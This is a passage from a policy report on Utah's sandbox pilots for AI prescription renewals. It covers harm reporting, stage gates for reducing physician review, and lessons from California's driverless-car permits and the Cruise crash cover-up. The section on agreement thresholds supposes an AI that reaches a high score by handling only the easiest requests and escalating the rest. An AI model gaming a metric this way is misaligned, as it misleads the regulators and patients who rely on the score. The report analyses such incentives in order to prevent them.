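The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars went into a monthly report. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also ended reporting of minor self-driving crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, and of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was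 towed. The longer deadline probably loses little information, because a first-day report often contains little more than the time and place. Dropping the tow-away crashes is harder to defend, because a car too damaged to drive is a fairly objective sign of a hard impact, and because the change makes counts from before and after June 2025 difficult to compare.

The order's main flaw is that it does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. In the first published data, from July 2021 to May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. These counts do not show that Tesla's system was more dangerous than others, because Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically,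 while some manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can estimate its crash rate, but they cannot do so for companies that keep their mileage private.

The reports may also include the same crash twice, because a manufacturer and an operator may both report it. Companies can ask the agency to keep the crash description and software version confidential, which makes it hard to tell whether an update fixed a fault.

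These reports are also hard to compare with records of human crashes, because the two leave out different things. Before the 2025 amendment, a self-driving car that another driver tapped at a red light could generate a federal report, while two human drivers might just have exchanged phone numbers. The highway safety agency estimates that police never record about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. A direct comparison with police data would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are. In prescribing, a direct comparison would probably make AI look safer than it is, because an AI company's list of known harms would be very short compared with what a careful study would find in ordinary care.

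### Complaints in Utah's legal-services sandbox

Utah had already run a sandbox that reported harm alongside the number of services delivered. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court, which regulates lawyers, began letting approved businesses offer legal services in ways its rules normally forbid. Some had owners who were not lawyers, and others used software or people without a law license to give legal help. The businesses regularly reported how many services they had delivered and what complaints they had received.

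The court's office looked for three kinds of harm: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to use one's legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of an unnecessary or inappropriate legal service. These definitions are specific enough that two reviewers would often classify a complaint the same way. The office published harm-related complaints alongside services delivered, and there was roughly one complaint for every few thousand services.

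That figure is more useful than "no serious incidents" because a reader can see how much activity produced it. But clients are badly placed to notice the second kind of harm. Someone who misses the deadline to contest an eviction because of bad advice may never learn that she had a defense. To find such cases, independent lawyers would have to read a sample of files, including those of satisfied clients. The denominator also mixes very different work, so the thousands of simple forms a business completes could hide its poor record on a few difficult cases.

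Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so Utah can learn little about it from complaints so far. At the legal rate of one complaint per few thousand services, the expected number of complaints is below one, and a service that caused harm at twice that rate would probably look the same.

### Looking for harm

Active surveillance means starting from a list of patients and finding out what happened to each of them. The State of Utah lists outside validation among its planned improvements to Doctronic's pilot, but that validation starts from the company's own reports, so it cannot find the man with kidney failure if he isn't in them.

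The cheapest remedy is to call patients. A nurse or researcher could call each patient two weeks and 90 days after a renewal to ask about new symptoms, emergency visits, changes to other drugs and whether the patient is still taking the pills. For 600 renewals, two ten-minute calls each would take 200 hours, which is not much for a pilot that may change state law. Gandhi and colleagues combined a patient survey with chart review and found that 25 percent of their patients had had an adverse drug event, though only 13 percent of the events were serious. Doctronic's contract postpones direct surveys until the third phase and intends them mainly to measure satisfaction. The surveys should start in the first phase, and callers should try especially hard to reach people who don't answer, because some of them may be in hospital.

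Patients forget or misunderstand things, so calls work best when combined with records. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared methods on 795 patient records from three US hospitals. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had caught 4 adverse events. Reviewers who searched the charts for warning signs, such as an antidote or a sudden stop to a drug, found 354. For the man on meloxicam, a reviewer would notice that the hospital had stopped a drug that an AI had renewed six weeks earlier.

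Utah's all-payer claims database collects insurance records from across the state and could show many such hospital visits. It would miss others, because people without insurance generate no claims and states cannot force employers that insure their own workers to contribute records. A service that charges $4 may attract quite a few uninsured patients, so the evaluators would need to call them or obtain their hospital records directly.

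Privacy rules make it harder to link Nolla's data to hospital records. Nolla's contract lets the company share individual-level data with outside auditors for validation, but only after removing identifying information. Without names or birth dates, auditors cannot look patients up in hospital records. The contract also permits sharing with third parties whom the patient has designated and explicitly agreed to. Nolla could therefore ask each patient at sign-up to let the state health department match the records and return only the results to the evaluators. The evaluators should report how many patients refused, since those with more complicated histories may be more reluctant.

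Pharmacists are another good source of information about harm, and Doctronic's pilot already includes them. They see which renewals came from an AI, often see the patient again when the supply runs out, and can refer doubtful renewals to a Doctronic physician. The contract makes the rate of these referrals a benchmark from the second phase. The referrals go to the company, but if copies also went to the state, Utah would have a record of concerns that did not depend on the company's reporting, for almost no extra effort.

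The people running a pilot can also learn from *near misses*, which are wrong decisions that could have harmed a patient but did not, for example because a physician refused to sign the renewal or a pharmacist stopped it. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so even a small pilot can have enough of them to measure and to show patterns, such as repeated trouble with one drug. Doctronic's physicians already rate the risk when they disagree with the AI, and the office could require a log that also includes errors caught by pharmacists and patients. The care-pathway pilots must also log hard stops, and even one missed hard stop is enough to keep a pilot from leaving full review.

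A rise in near misses in these logs may mean that the software got worse or that pharmacists have learned what to look for. When physicians stop approving renewals in advance, they can no longer prevent the mistakes they find. The count of near misses will then fall as the risk to patients rises, so patient follow-up should increase at that point.

Some failures appear only when someone tries to cause them. The state learned from an outside adversarial test of Doctronic about misuse that ordinary patients' reports might never reveal.

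### Making honesty pay

A company in a pilot has strong reasons not to look too hard for harm. Officials told the medical board in April that the AI office has "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In the care-pathway pilots, a severe event stops autonomous decisions at once. These rules protect patients, but they also mean that a young company can lose the permission its business depends on after one honest report.

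The incentive is easy to state roughly. Let *C* be what a report costs the company, *P* the penalty for hiding the event and *q* the chance that the state finds out. Leaving aside conscience and reputation, the company does better to report only if

*qP* > *C*

If reporting an event leads to a pause that would cost a company $200,000, and the state discovers 1 hidden event in 10, the penalty for hiding one must exceed $2 million to make reporting the better choice. If calls and hospital records raise the chance of discovery to one half, the penalty only has to exceed $400,000. Active surveillance therefore finds more cases and also makes a moderate penalty effective. A very large penalty is a poor substitute, because raising it beyond what a startup can pay does not deter the startup further.

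Doctronic's contract sets no specific fine for concealment. If the company fails in its duties, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. Ordinary civil and criminal law still applies. Under a clearer rule, a company that knowingly hid or misdescribed a serious event would lose its permission and could not apply again for several years. The rule should also cover reports that omit the worst fact, as Cruise's did when they left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

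Companies that report problems promptly should get some protection in return. Aviation has a well-tested model. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. A state could promise that a near miss reported within 24 hours will not by itself count against a company's progress to the next phase. It should not extend this promise to injuries, and patients must keep their right to sue. Employees and contracted physicians who report directly to the state also need protection, because they may know of a problem before the company's managers admit it.

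The care-pathway rule for automatic pauses could pause the AI too often if Utah extended it to older or sicker patients. Suppose a renewal pilot has 1,000 patients, and 1 in 10 of them is hospitalized each year for reasons unrelated to the AI, or about eight hospital stays a month. If every stay counts as a severe adverse event and triggers a pause, the AI will almost never work autonomously, and the company will soon look for reasons to classify the stays as something else. The problem is much smaller for Nolla's patients, who are adults using skin creams for acne.

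The solution is to define harm broadly for reporting and more narrowly for pausing the AI. The company would report every hospital stay it learns of, and an outside physician would review each one within a day or two. The AI would stop if the physician found a plausible link between a stay and its decision, or if stays rose clearly above the normal rate for similar patients. The pause could cover one drug or one kind of patient if the fault was that specific. Critical software failures should still stop the AI entirely and immediately, because they may affect every patient and, unlike hospital stays, do not happen by coincidence.

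Outside data sources help because the company cannot control them. In August 2026 the patient-safety organization ECRI opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors and malfunctions (Pennic 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). A hospital that suspects an AI renewal caused harm could report it there without going through Doctronic. Because reports are voluntary and there is no count of total AI uses, the network is better at revealing a new kind of failure than at measuring how often it happens.

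Patients are another outside source of reports, and contract terms affect whether they speak up. Someone who has clicked through a statement that the company accepts no liability may see little point in complaining. Nolla's contract forbids such terms for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the state's slides mention changes to Doctronic's terms to clarify liability. Nolla's contract does let the company make factual statements about the pilot, which would include "No serious incidents reported," as long as they do not imply that the state endorses it. Utah could require any company that uses that sentence to add how many patients it followed up, for how long and by what method.

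## Deciding when to reduce human review

A pilot's record matters most when the state decides whether physicians can stop checking the AI's decisions before they take effect. Utah controls this step with *stage gates*, which are conditions a company must meet before it can reduce human review or widen the AI's scope. How well a gate protects patients depends on what the company must show, on how many cases, and who decides whether it has succeeded.

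### The gates in Utah's agreements

Published accounts of Doctronic's first gate differ on what 250 refers to. Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The gate was originally 250 filled prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ. Under the signed contract, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000.

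The contract is the definitive source for what the parties first agreed, and the FAQ is the best authority for the current rule of 250 filled prescriptions per medication group. Someone who takes three blood-pressure drugs counts once under the original rule and three times under the new one, so the 250 prescriptions for a group could come from fewer than 100 people.

The new rule will also take a long time to satisfy. Doctronic's AI has handled fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most 67 a month. At that pace, nine groups would need almost three years to reach 250 prescriptions each, even if requests were spread evenly, and the contract can last only two years. Some groups also still contain quite different drugs. One includes both aspirin and apixaban, so it could advance on a record made up mostly of aspirin.

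Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives no numbers for its benchmarks and does not specify whether the AI's approval rate should be high or low. A company could easily try to raise that rate by escalating fewer cases. The office says in its FAQ that companies gain nothing by doing so, and that pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". As written, though, the contract moves the pilot from one phase to the next after a set number of patients. Like California's mileage thresholds for driverless cars, a patient count measures how much testing took place, not how well it went.

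Utah's later pilots do have numbers. A Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet gives them for Legion Health, and the FAQ gives them for Nolla Health.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every case in advance | 250 prescriptions per drug group (originally 250 patients in all) | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Gate to autonomous decisions | Benchmarks without numbers, and the office's approval | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops |
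| Physicians review cases afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ as well. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician who approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then daily reviews covering 500 patients, then a weekly sample. The FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two independent physicians at the start and a clean record "across hundreds of cases", which 100 patients are probably too few to provide. Neither summary is binding, but Nolla's signed agreement with the office requires the company to follow the safety protocol in Schedule B, so checking that protocol would show which version is right. In the meantime, the FAQ deserves more weight because the office has to enforce the terms.

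Because each pilot has its own gates, the same performance could pass in one and fail in another. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of its recommended renewals, which would fail both of the other companies' gates. At least one of two physicians approved 97 percent, which would pass Nolla's gates but fail Legion's. The office should therefore set both the required percentage and the definition of agreement for each gate before anyone knows the results.

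### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that physicians review 250 recommendations and find none that would have seriously harmed a patient. The AI's true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be well above zero. If that rate is *p*, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous recommendation in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives

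*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 250 clean cases, the upper bound is 3/250, or 1.2 percent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 percent. For a law that led to 100,000 renewals a year, 1,200 would be dangerous at that upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but passing the first gate does not show whether it is.

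The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous recommendation. If they detect only a share *d* of them, the rate of detected events is *pd*, and the same steps give

*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

A physician who never sees the patient's chart will miss some dangers, and much harm also goes unreported once patients have the drug. If reviewers catch half of the dangerous cases, the upper bound on the rate of such cases after 250 reviews doubles to 2.4 percent.

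| Cases with no event found | Upper bound if reviewers catch everything | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The third row is Doctronic's original plan for its first two phases combined. The last row is the number of renewals needed to rule out a rate of one dangerous renewal in 10,000. At 67 renewals a month, Doctronic would need more than 37 years to reach that number.

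How strict a gate should be depends on what protection remains after it, so it would be unreasonable to demand 30,000 cases before any reduction in review. When Doctronic moves to its second phase, physicians will still read every case, so they can catch many mistakes before a patient has taken much of the drug. A bound of about 1 percent may be tolerable there for most drugs. In the third phase, physicians will read at most 10 percent of renewals, so the second gate should be much stricter. The original plan followed this pattern, requiring 250 patients before the first gate and 1,000 before the second.

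Its weak point is that the contract requires physicians to review every renewal in the second phase but sets no deadline. A review three weeks late does little for someone on a blood thinner, though the delay hardly matters for a vitamin. Nolla's schedule of weekly or daily reviews is more specific, though it covers much less dangerous drugs.

The gate that requires no missed hard stops needs its own sample size, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. One example is a pregnant woman asking for an acne drug. If Nolla treats 300 patients and only 20 of them meet a condition for stopping, the relevant *n* is 20. No misses in 20 cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14 percent (the shortcut gives 15). The company can cheaply add cases by using simulated patients. If the software correctly stops in all of 300 simulated cases, with the conditions stated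 in varied and sometimes misleading ways, the bound falls to 1 percent, at least for patients who resemble the simulations.

### Testing an agreement threshold

How strict a 95 percent threshold is depends on how the state interprets it. Under the simplest interpretation, the company passes if physicians agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's recommendations, which allows 12 disagreements in 250 cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of exactly 95 percent would then pass about half the time, and one with a true rate of 93 percent would pass about 1 time in 10.

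The stricter reading asks whether the record shows that the true rate is above 95 percent. Assume it is exactly 95 percent, and calculate the chance of *k* or fewer disagreements in 250 cases:

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ C(250, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95²⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

The chance is about 3 percent for *k* = 6 and about 6.5 percent for *k* = 7. At the usual 5 percent level, the company can therefore have at most 6 disagreements, an observed agreement of 97.6 percent.

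| Gate | Cases | Disagreements allowed by the simple reading | Disagreements allowed by the strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| At least 95% | 250 | 12 | 6 |
| More than 98% | 250 | 4 | 1 |
| More than 99% | 1,000 | 9 | 4 |

The bottom two rows use Legion's gates. Utah's summaries do not specify either reading, and most people would assume the simple one.

The strict reading can fail good systems. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's treatment recommendations before the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. If the true agreement rate in the pilot is exactly 96 percent, the AI should pass a 95 percent threshold, but under the strict reading it would have only a 1 in 8 chance of passing with 250 cases. It would need roughly 2,700 cases for an 80 percent chance. An AI with a true rate of 98 percent would pass about three-quarters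 of the time with 250 cases.

Utah could reasonably choose either reading, or something between them, depending on which mistake worries it more. Wrongly holding back a good system may well be the worse mistake for acne creams, but for blood thinners it is worse to let a bad system proceed. The agreement should include the choice, because otherwise a company that finishes with 9 disagreements in 250 will argue for the simple reading and its critics will argue for the strict one.

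A very high threshold can also backfire. By the rough estimate from Doctronic's data, two physicians would agree on only about 88 percent of recommended renewals. An AI that has to reach 98 percent agreement may manage it only by keeping the easiest requests and escalating the rest. The state should therefore specify the mix of cases the threshold applies to and report the escalation rate with the score.

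### What sampling will find

After the last gate, physicians review only a sample of cases. Suppose five harmful renewals occur in a month and physicians review a random 10 percent of cases. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With a 5 percent sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, the chance is 23 percent. The reviewer would then still have to recognize the case as harmful.

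At Doctronic's average pace so far, physicians reviewing a 5 to 10 percent sample would see three to seven cases a month. Volume would presumably grow once the AI worked alone, but evidence would still accumulate slowly, because reviewing another 1,250 cases would require 12,500 to 25,000 renewals.

The state can be far more likely to find harmful renewals with the same number of reviews if it samples the risky cases more heavily. For example, a month might have 1,000 renewals, 100 of them for high-risk drugs, and five harmful renewals, four of them in the high-risk group. A plain 10 percent sample takes 100 reviews and has the 41 percent chance, already calculated, of including at least one harmful renewal. If physicians instead use those 100 reviews on 55 of the high-risk renewals and 45 of the other 900, the chance rises to about 96 percent. The state then has to reweight the overall error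 rate to reflect the real mix of drugs, which is simple because it knows the sampling rates.

Reducing review for low-risk drugs works only if officials correctly predict which drugs are low-risk. Reviewing a small random sample of cases involving those drugs guards against misclassification. Nolla's rules also sensibly require physicians to review every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

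### Writing the rules before the data arrive

Utah has changed its measurements during Doctronic's pilot. In its status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it and the company had adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement" to measure safety first and economic and public health outcomes later. The change to 250 prescriptions per group also came after the contract. Both changes are defensible, and the second made the requirement for reducing human review harder to meet. But the same flexibility would let the parties loosen a requirement that the company was about to fail, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had changed it for a good reason or to help the company pass.

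Rules written in advance avoid this. For one group of drugs in a renewal pilot, they might look like this, where an "unsafe renewal" is one that an outside physician with the full chart would have refused:

| Decision | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Advance | Physicians disagree with at most 6 of 250 recommendations, none of the 250 would have caused serious harm, and the software catches all 300 simulated hard stops |
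| Extend review | The company misses the agreement limit but has no dangerous recommendation; it may try once more with 250 new cases |
| Pause | An outside physician finds a plausible link between a serious injury and an AI decision, or reviewers find 6 unsafe renewals within 250 cases |
| Stop | The company cannot explain and fix the cause of a pause within 60 days, a second linked injury follows the restart, or the company concealed an event |

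The figure of 6 unsafe renewals assumes that the state will tolerate a rate of 1 percent. At that rate, 250 cases would contain 2.5 on average and 6 or more only about 4 percent of the time, so 6 is a fairly strong sign that the true rate is higher. A single dangerous recommendation in 250 cases raises the upper bound on the rate from 1.2 percent to about 1.9. That doesn't prove the software is unacceptable, but it is enough to delay an advance, because waiting does patients relatively little harm when a physician is already handling their requests.

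These rules would make the office's decisions more predictable, so that a company knows what it has to achieve and the public can see when officials depart from the plan. The office could still end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

**Repeated attempts** weaken any such rule. An AI with a true agreement rate of 93 percent has about a 10 percent chance of passing the simple 95 percent gate. If the company can keep collecting new sets of 250 cases until it passes, the chance of passing within five attempts is 42 percent, even if the software does not improve. Checking a running total every day causes a similar problem, because the company can ask to advance on the day its score happens to peak. The remedy is to set a maximum number of attempts and make each one harder to pass. The strict test's limit of 6 disagreements should fall to 5 if two attempts are allowed, and to 4 if five are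 allowed.

The state can watch for harm continuously while it considers reducing human review only on fixed dates. Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm, but needlessly pausing the pilot for a few days is a much smaller mistake than missing a danger.

Software changes also weaken the rules. If a company replaces its model halfway through 250 clean cases, the upper bound on each version's error rate is 2.4 percent instead of 1.2 percent. A company that corrects its software after reading the physicians' objections should not count those cases again, even if the new version gets them all right, because the company already knew the answers when it made the corrections.

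Changes to the drug list can improve a record in the same way. Removing the heart drug flecainide made Doctronic's pilot safer. But if a company drops a drug on which its software has made mistakes, those mistakes should stay in the software's record, because an AI that overlooked an interaction with one drug may overlook interactions with others.

### The medical board's objection

Someone has to decide whether a gate's conditions are met, and Utah's Medical Licensing Board had no part in that decision for Doctronic's pilot. The board wrote that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and on April 20, 2026, it recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately "pending further discussion" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a refill may seem "an innocuous task", but each one needs a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions,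 which is why the law requires a physician's authorization. The board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch, and it accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients.

In its letter, the board dated the agreement to January 2026, when the state announced it. The parties had signed it in October, so the board had been left out for longer than the letter suggests. The contract even provides for sending Doctronic's benchmark results to the board.

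The state replied the next day with the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), in which the heads of the division and the AI office declined to suspend the pilot. They wrote that several medical professionals had examined it before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They considered the pilot "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician approved every renewal in the first phase. They denied that the state had any interest in a company's financial success and described the board's role as advisory. They also objected to the form of the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed outside a public meeting.

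The reply offered the board a larger role. Its members could examine the pilot's data alongside officials, comment on new proposals and suggest specialists to review them. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it was taking part in the process "as designed".

The state had the better argument about suspension. The board reported no harm in its letter, and a halt in the first phase would mostly have stopped physicians from checking the AI's work. The state's reply was much weaker on the move to the second phase. It said Doctronic would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety", but the state set no numerical threshold and gave the board no say in whether the company had met that requirement. The board might have achieved more by asking for those two things than for a suspension. Its complaint about consultation was also sound. Medical reviewers chosen by the AI office can improve a proposal,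 but they cannot replace the body the state set up to advise it on medical practice.

The accusation about money is harder to support, since the letter offered no evidence for it. The board also has a financial interest, because all 11 signatories are physicians or physician assistants, whose professions stand to lose work if software can renew prescriptions. Professional boards have misused their power to shut out competitors before. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, that had claimed immunity from antitrust law after driving non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. Nothing suggests that Utah's board acted from that motive, but this conflict of interest is a reason not to give any profession a veto over its competitors.

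### What changed afterwards

The board's AI working group now comments on proposals before approval. In slides for the board, the State of Utah asked for help judging both current and new pilots. The board still wanted Doctronic's pilot halted in July, as Constantin reported, but the process for later pilots was clearly better. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla worked with the board before its launch, and that practicing physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design.

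Independent evaluation has also advanced. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* relays Michelle Mello's criticism that there was little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation. According to the state's later slides, an independent evaluation had begun. In October 2026, Stevens reported that outside evaluators would join the program. Around the same time, the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organizations to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

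According to the FAQ, outside auditors and academic health organizations review the care-pathway pilots' decision logs, without patients' names, and try to break the system's guardrails. Both are useful, and testing the guardrails can produce simulated hard stops, which are rare with real patients. Nolla's agreement refers to auditors whom the office has vetted. Vetting should keep out a firm friendly to the company, but it also lets the office control who checks its own program.

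Complete independence is probably impossible in a state with few experts. The partial list of the office's healthcare advisory group includes two people from the University of Utah, one from Intermountain Health and a partner at SpringTide Ventures, an investment firm. The office needs their knowledge of medicine and the industry, but it should publish their financial interests and keep anyone who advised on a pilot's design from judging its results. Evaluators should also have the right to publish their findings without the office's or the company's permission. If they can only submit a report to the office, the public will have to trust officials to release the unfavorable parts.

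### An office with two jobs

The FAQ lists the office's three objectives as "Observe and Learn, Protect the Public, and Foster Innovation". The last two can conflict when the office decides whether to reduce human review. An office that recruits companies and promotes its sandbox looks more successful when pilots advance, while a patient harmed by an unsafe renewal may never appear in its figures. The Atomic Energy Commission had this problem on a larger scale because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation to a separate agency.

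There is a good case for combining the two tasks in a small program. An office whose only job was to protect the public would have little reason to approve any pilot, because it would take the blame for harm and get no credit for patients who found care sooner. Utah would then learn nothing about AI renewals, including whether they are dangerous. The existing office also has a strong interest in avoiding a scandal, which could end the program. It has not rushed Doctronic, whose pilot was still in its first phase when Tanner reported on it.

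The licensing division provides one check because it must also sign the prescribing agreements. Its director signed Doctronic's contract and later signed the letter defending it, so he was defending a decision he had helped make. His signature is therefore a better check before a pilot starts than when it is due to move to a later phase. The FAQ mentions only the AI office's approval for Doctronic's move to the second phase.

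Clinical trials handle a similar conflict with *data monitoring committees*. A few outside clinicians and a statistician review the results during the trial and use rules written before it began to recommend whether to continue. The sponsor usually doesn't see the comparison between groups until the end. Utah could adapt this without creating a new agency. The board's working group and outside specialists would help decide what counts as a serious error and which drugs to group together. An independent evaluator would count the cases and state whether the company had met the written conditions. The AI office and the licensing division would still make the final decision, but they would have to publish their reasons before advancing a pilot that had not met the conditions.

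This arrangement depends heavily on having a numerical limit. If the limit is 6 disagreements in 250 cases, people with different views on AI can still agree that 9 is too many. A committee asked only whether Doctronic has shown "consistent safety" would have to rely on its members' instincts about AI, and the result would depend largely on who had appointed them.

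## California: staged permits for driverless cars

California was using stage gates long before Utah had an AI office. A 2012 law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for operating self-driving cars safely, according to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). The department issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and for driverless testing and commercial service in 2018. The department's experience is useful to Utah because it had to replace its main performance measure and once suspended a company that had passed every gate.

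### The permit ladder

A company starts with a permit to test its cars with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over if needed. The company must show that it can pay for any damage. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the requirements for these drivers, including training, three years of driving experience and no drunk driving in the past ten years. The state asks for little evidence about the software at this step because it relies on the driver. Utah relies on physicians in the same way when they approve every renewal, but a safety driver may have only a second to decide, much less time than a physician has.

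The next permit allows testing with nobody at the wheel. The company needs a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to handle the vehicle. Since April 2026, it must also complete a minimum number of test miles and describe its *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A third permit, for deployment, lets the company offer its cars commercially. According to the law firm Covington, the DMV must first give public notice and find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of injury or death. The rules do not define that phrase, so final approval depends on officials' judgment.

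A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services. The commission issues its own permits in stages, from pilot programs without fares to paid service.

| Permit | Who is in control | Main evidence for a light vehicle since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, testing with a driver | Software, with a safety driver ready to take over | Ability to pay damages, trained drivers |
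| DMV, driverless testing | Software | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, safety case, plan for first responders |
| DMV, deployment | Software | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, finding of no unreasonable risk |
| Utilities Commission, driverless passenger service | Software | DMV permit, passenger safety plan |

In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, but only six had ever received a permit for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment. Most of what California has learned about the later stages therefore comes from two companies, General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo.

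### How disengagement reports failed

For more than a decade, the best-known figures from California's tests were *disengagements*. A company had to report each time its technology failed and gave up control, or the safety driver had to take over for safety reasons. Journalists often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

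One reason is that companies had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A cautious company might report every time a driver grabbed the wheel, while another might report only the takeovers it believed had prevented a crash. The second company would look better even if its cars drove worse.

Companies also tested on different roads. Suppose two companies use identical software, which needs a takeover every 1,000 miles downtown and every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. One company does 90 percent of its testing downtown and reports a disengagement about every 1,100 miles. The other does 90 percent in the suburbs and reports one about every 6,900 miles. The second company looks six times better because it tested on easier roads. The reports also did not cover tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation, so a company could do its hardest tests there.

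The worst incentive was for companies to let safety drivers wait a little longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. Companies have this incentive if a low count of takeovers looks good. A prescribing pilot would create a similar incentive if it ranked companies by how rarely physicians overruled the AI.

The reporting requirement also covered only testing, not commercial service, so California lost this information when the cars began carrying large numbers of passengers.

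RSI Coalition (2017) listed these disengagement reports among draft rules that it considered "unrelated to the safe operation of autonomous vehicles", but the DMV kept them until 2026. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the industry saw no link between disengagements and safety and preferred direct comparisons with human drivers. The department eventually agreed, writing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers.

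Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a *system failure*, a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably. This removes much of the noise, but companies still have to classify each takeover. The new measure may also miss important mistakes, such as when the software steers toward a closed lane and the driver stops it. The company could argue that the software made a bad decision but didn't malfunction. The DMV should require companies to keep a record of every takeover so that its staff can check a sample of the unreported ones.

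### The Cruise crash

In August 2023, the Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV had no formal penalty milder than suspending a permit, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California State Assembly.

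On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but here it badly injured someone trapped under the car.

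Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The department said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that it hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm agreed with the department that the employees had not pointed out the dragging, which was the most important fact for officials to know.

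The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full footage, received it on October 13, and suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24. Its reasons included the risk to the public and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information.

Penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
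| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to federal investigators |

These add up to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

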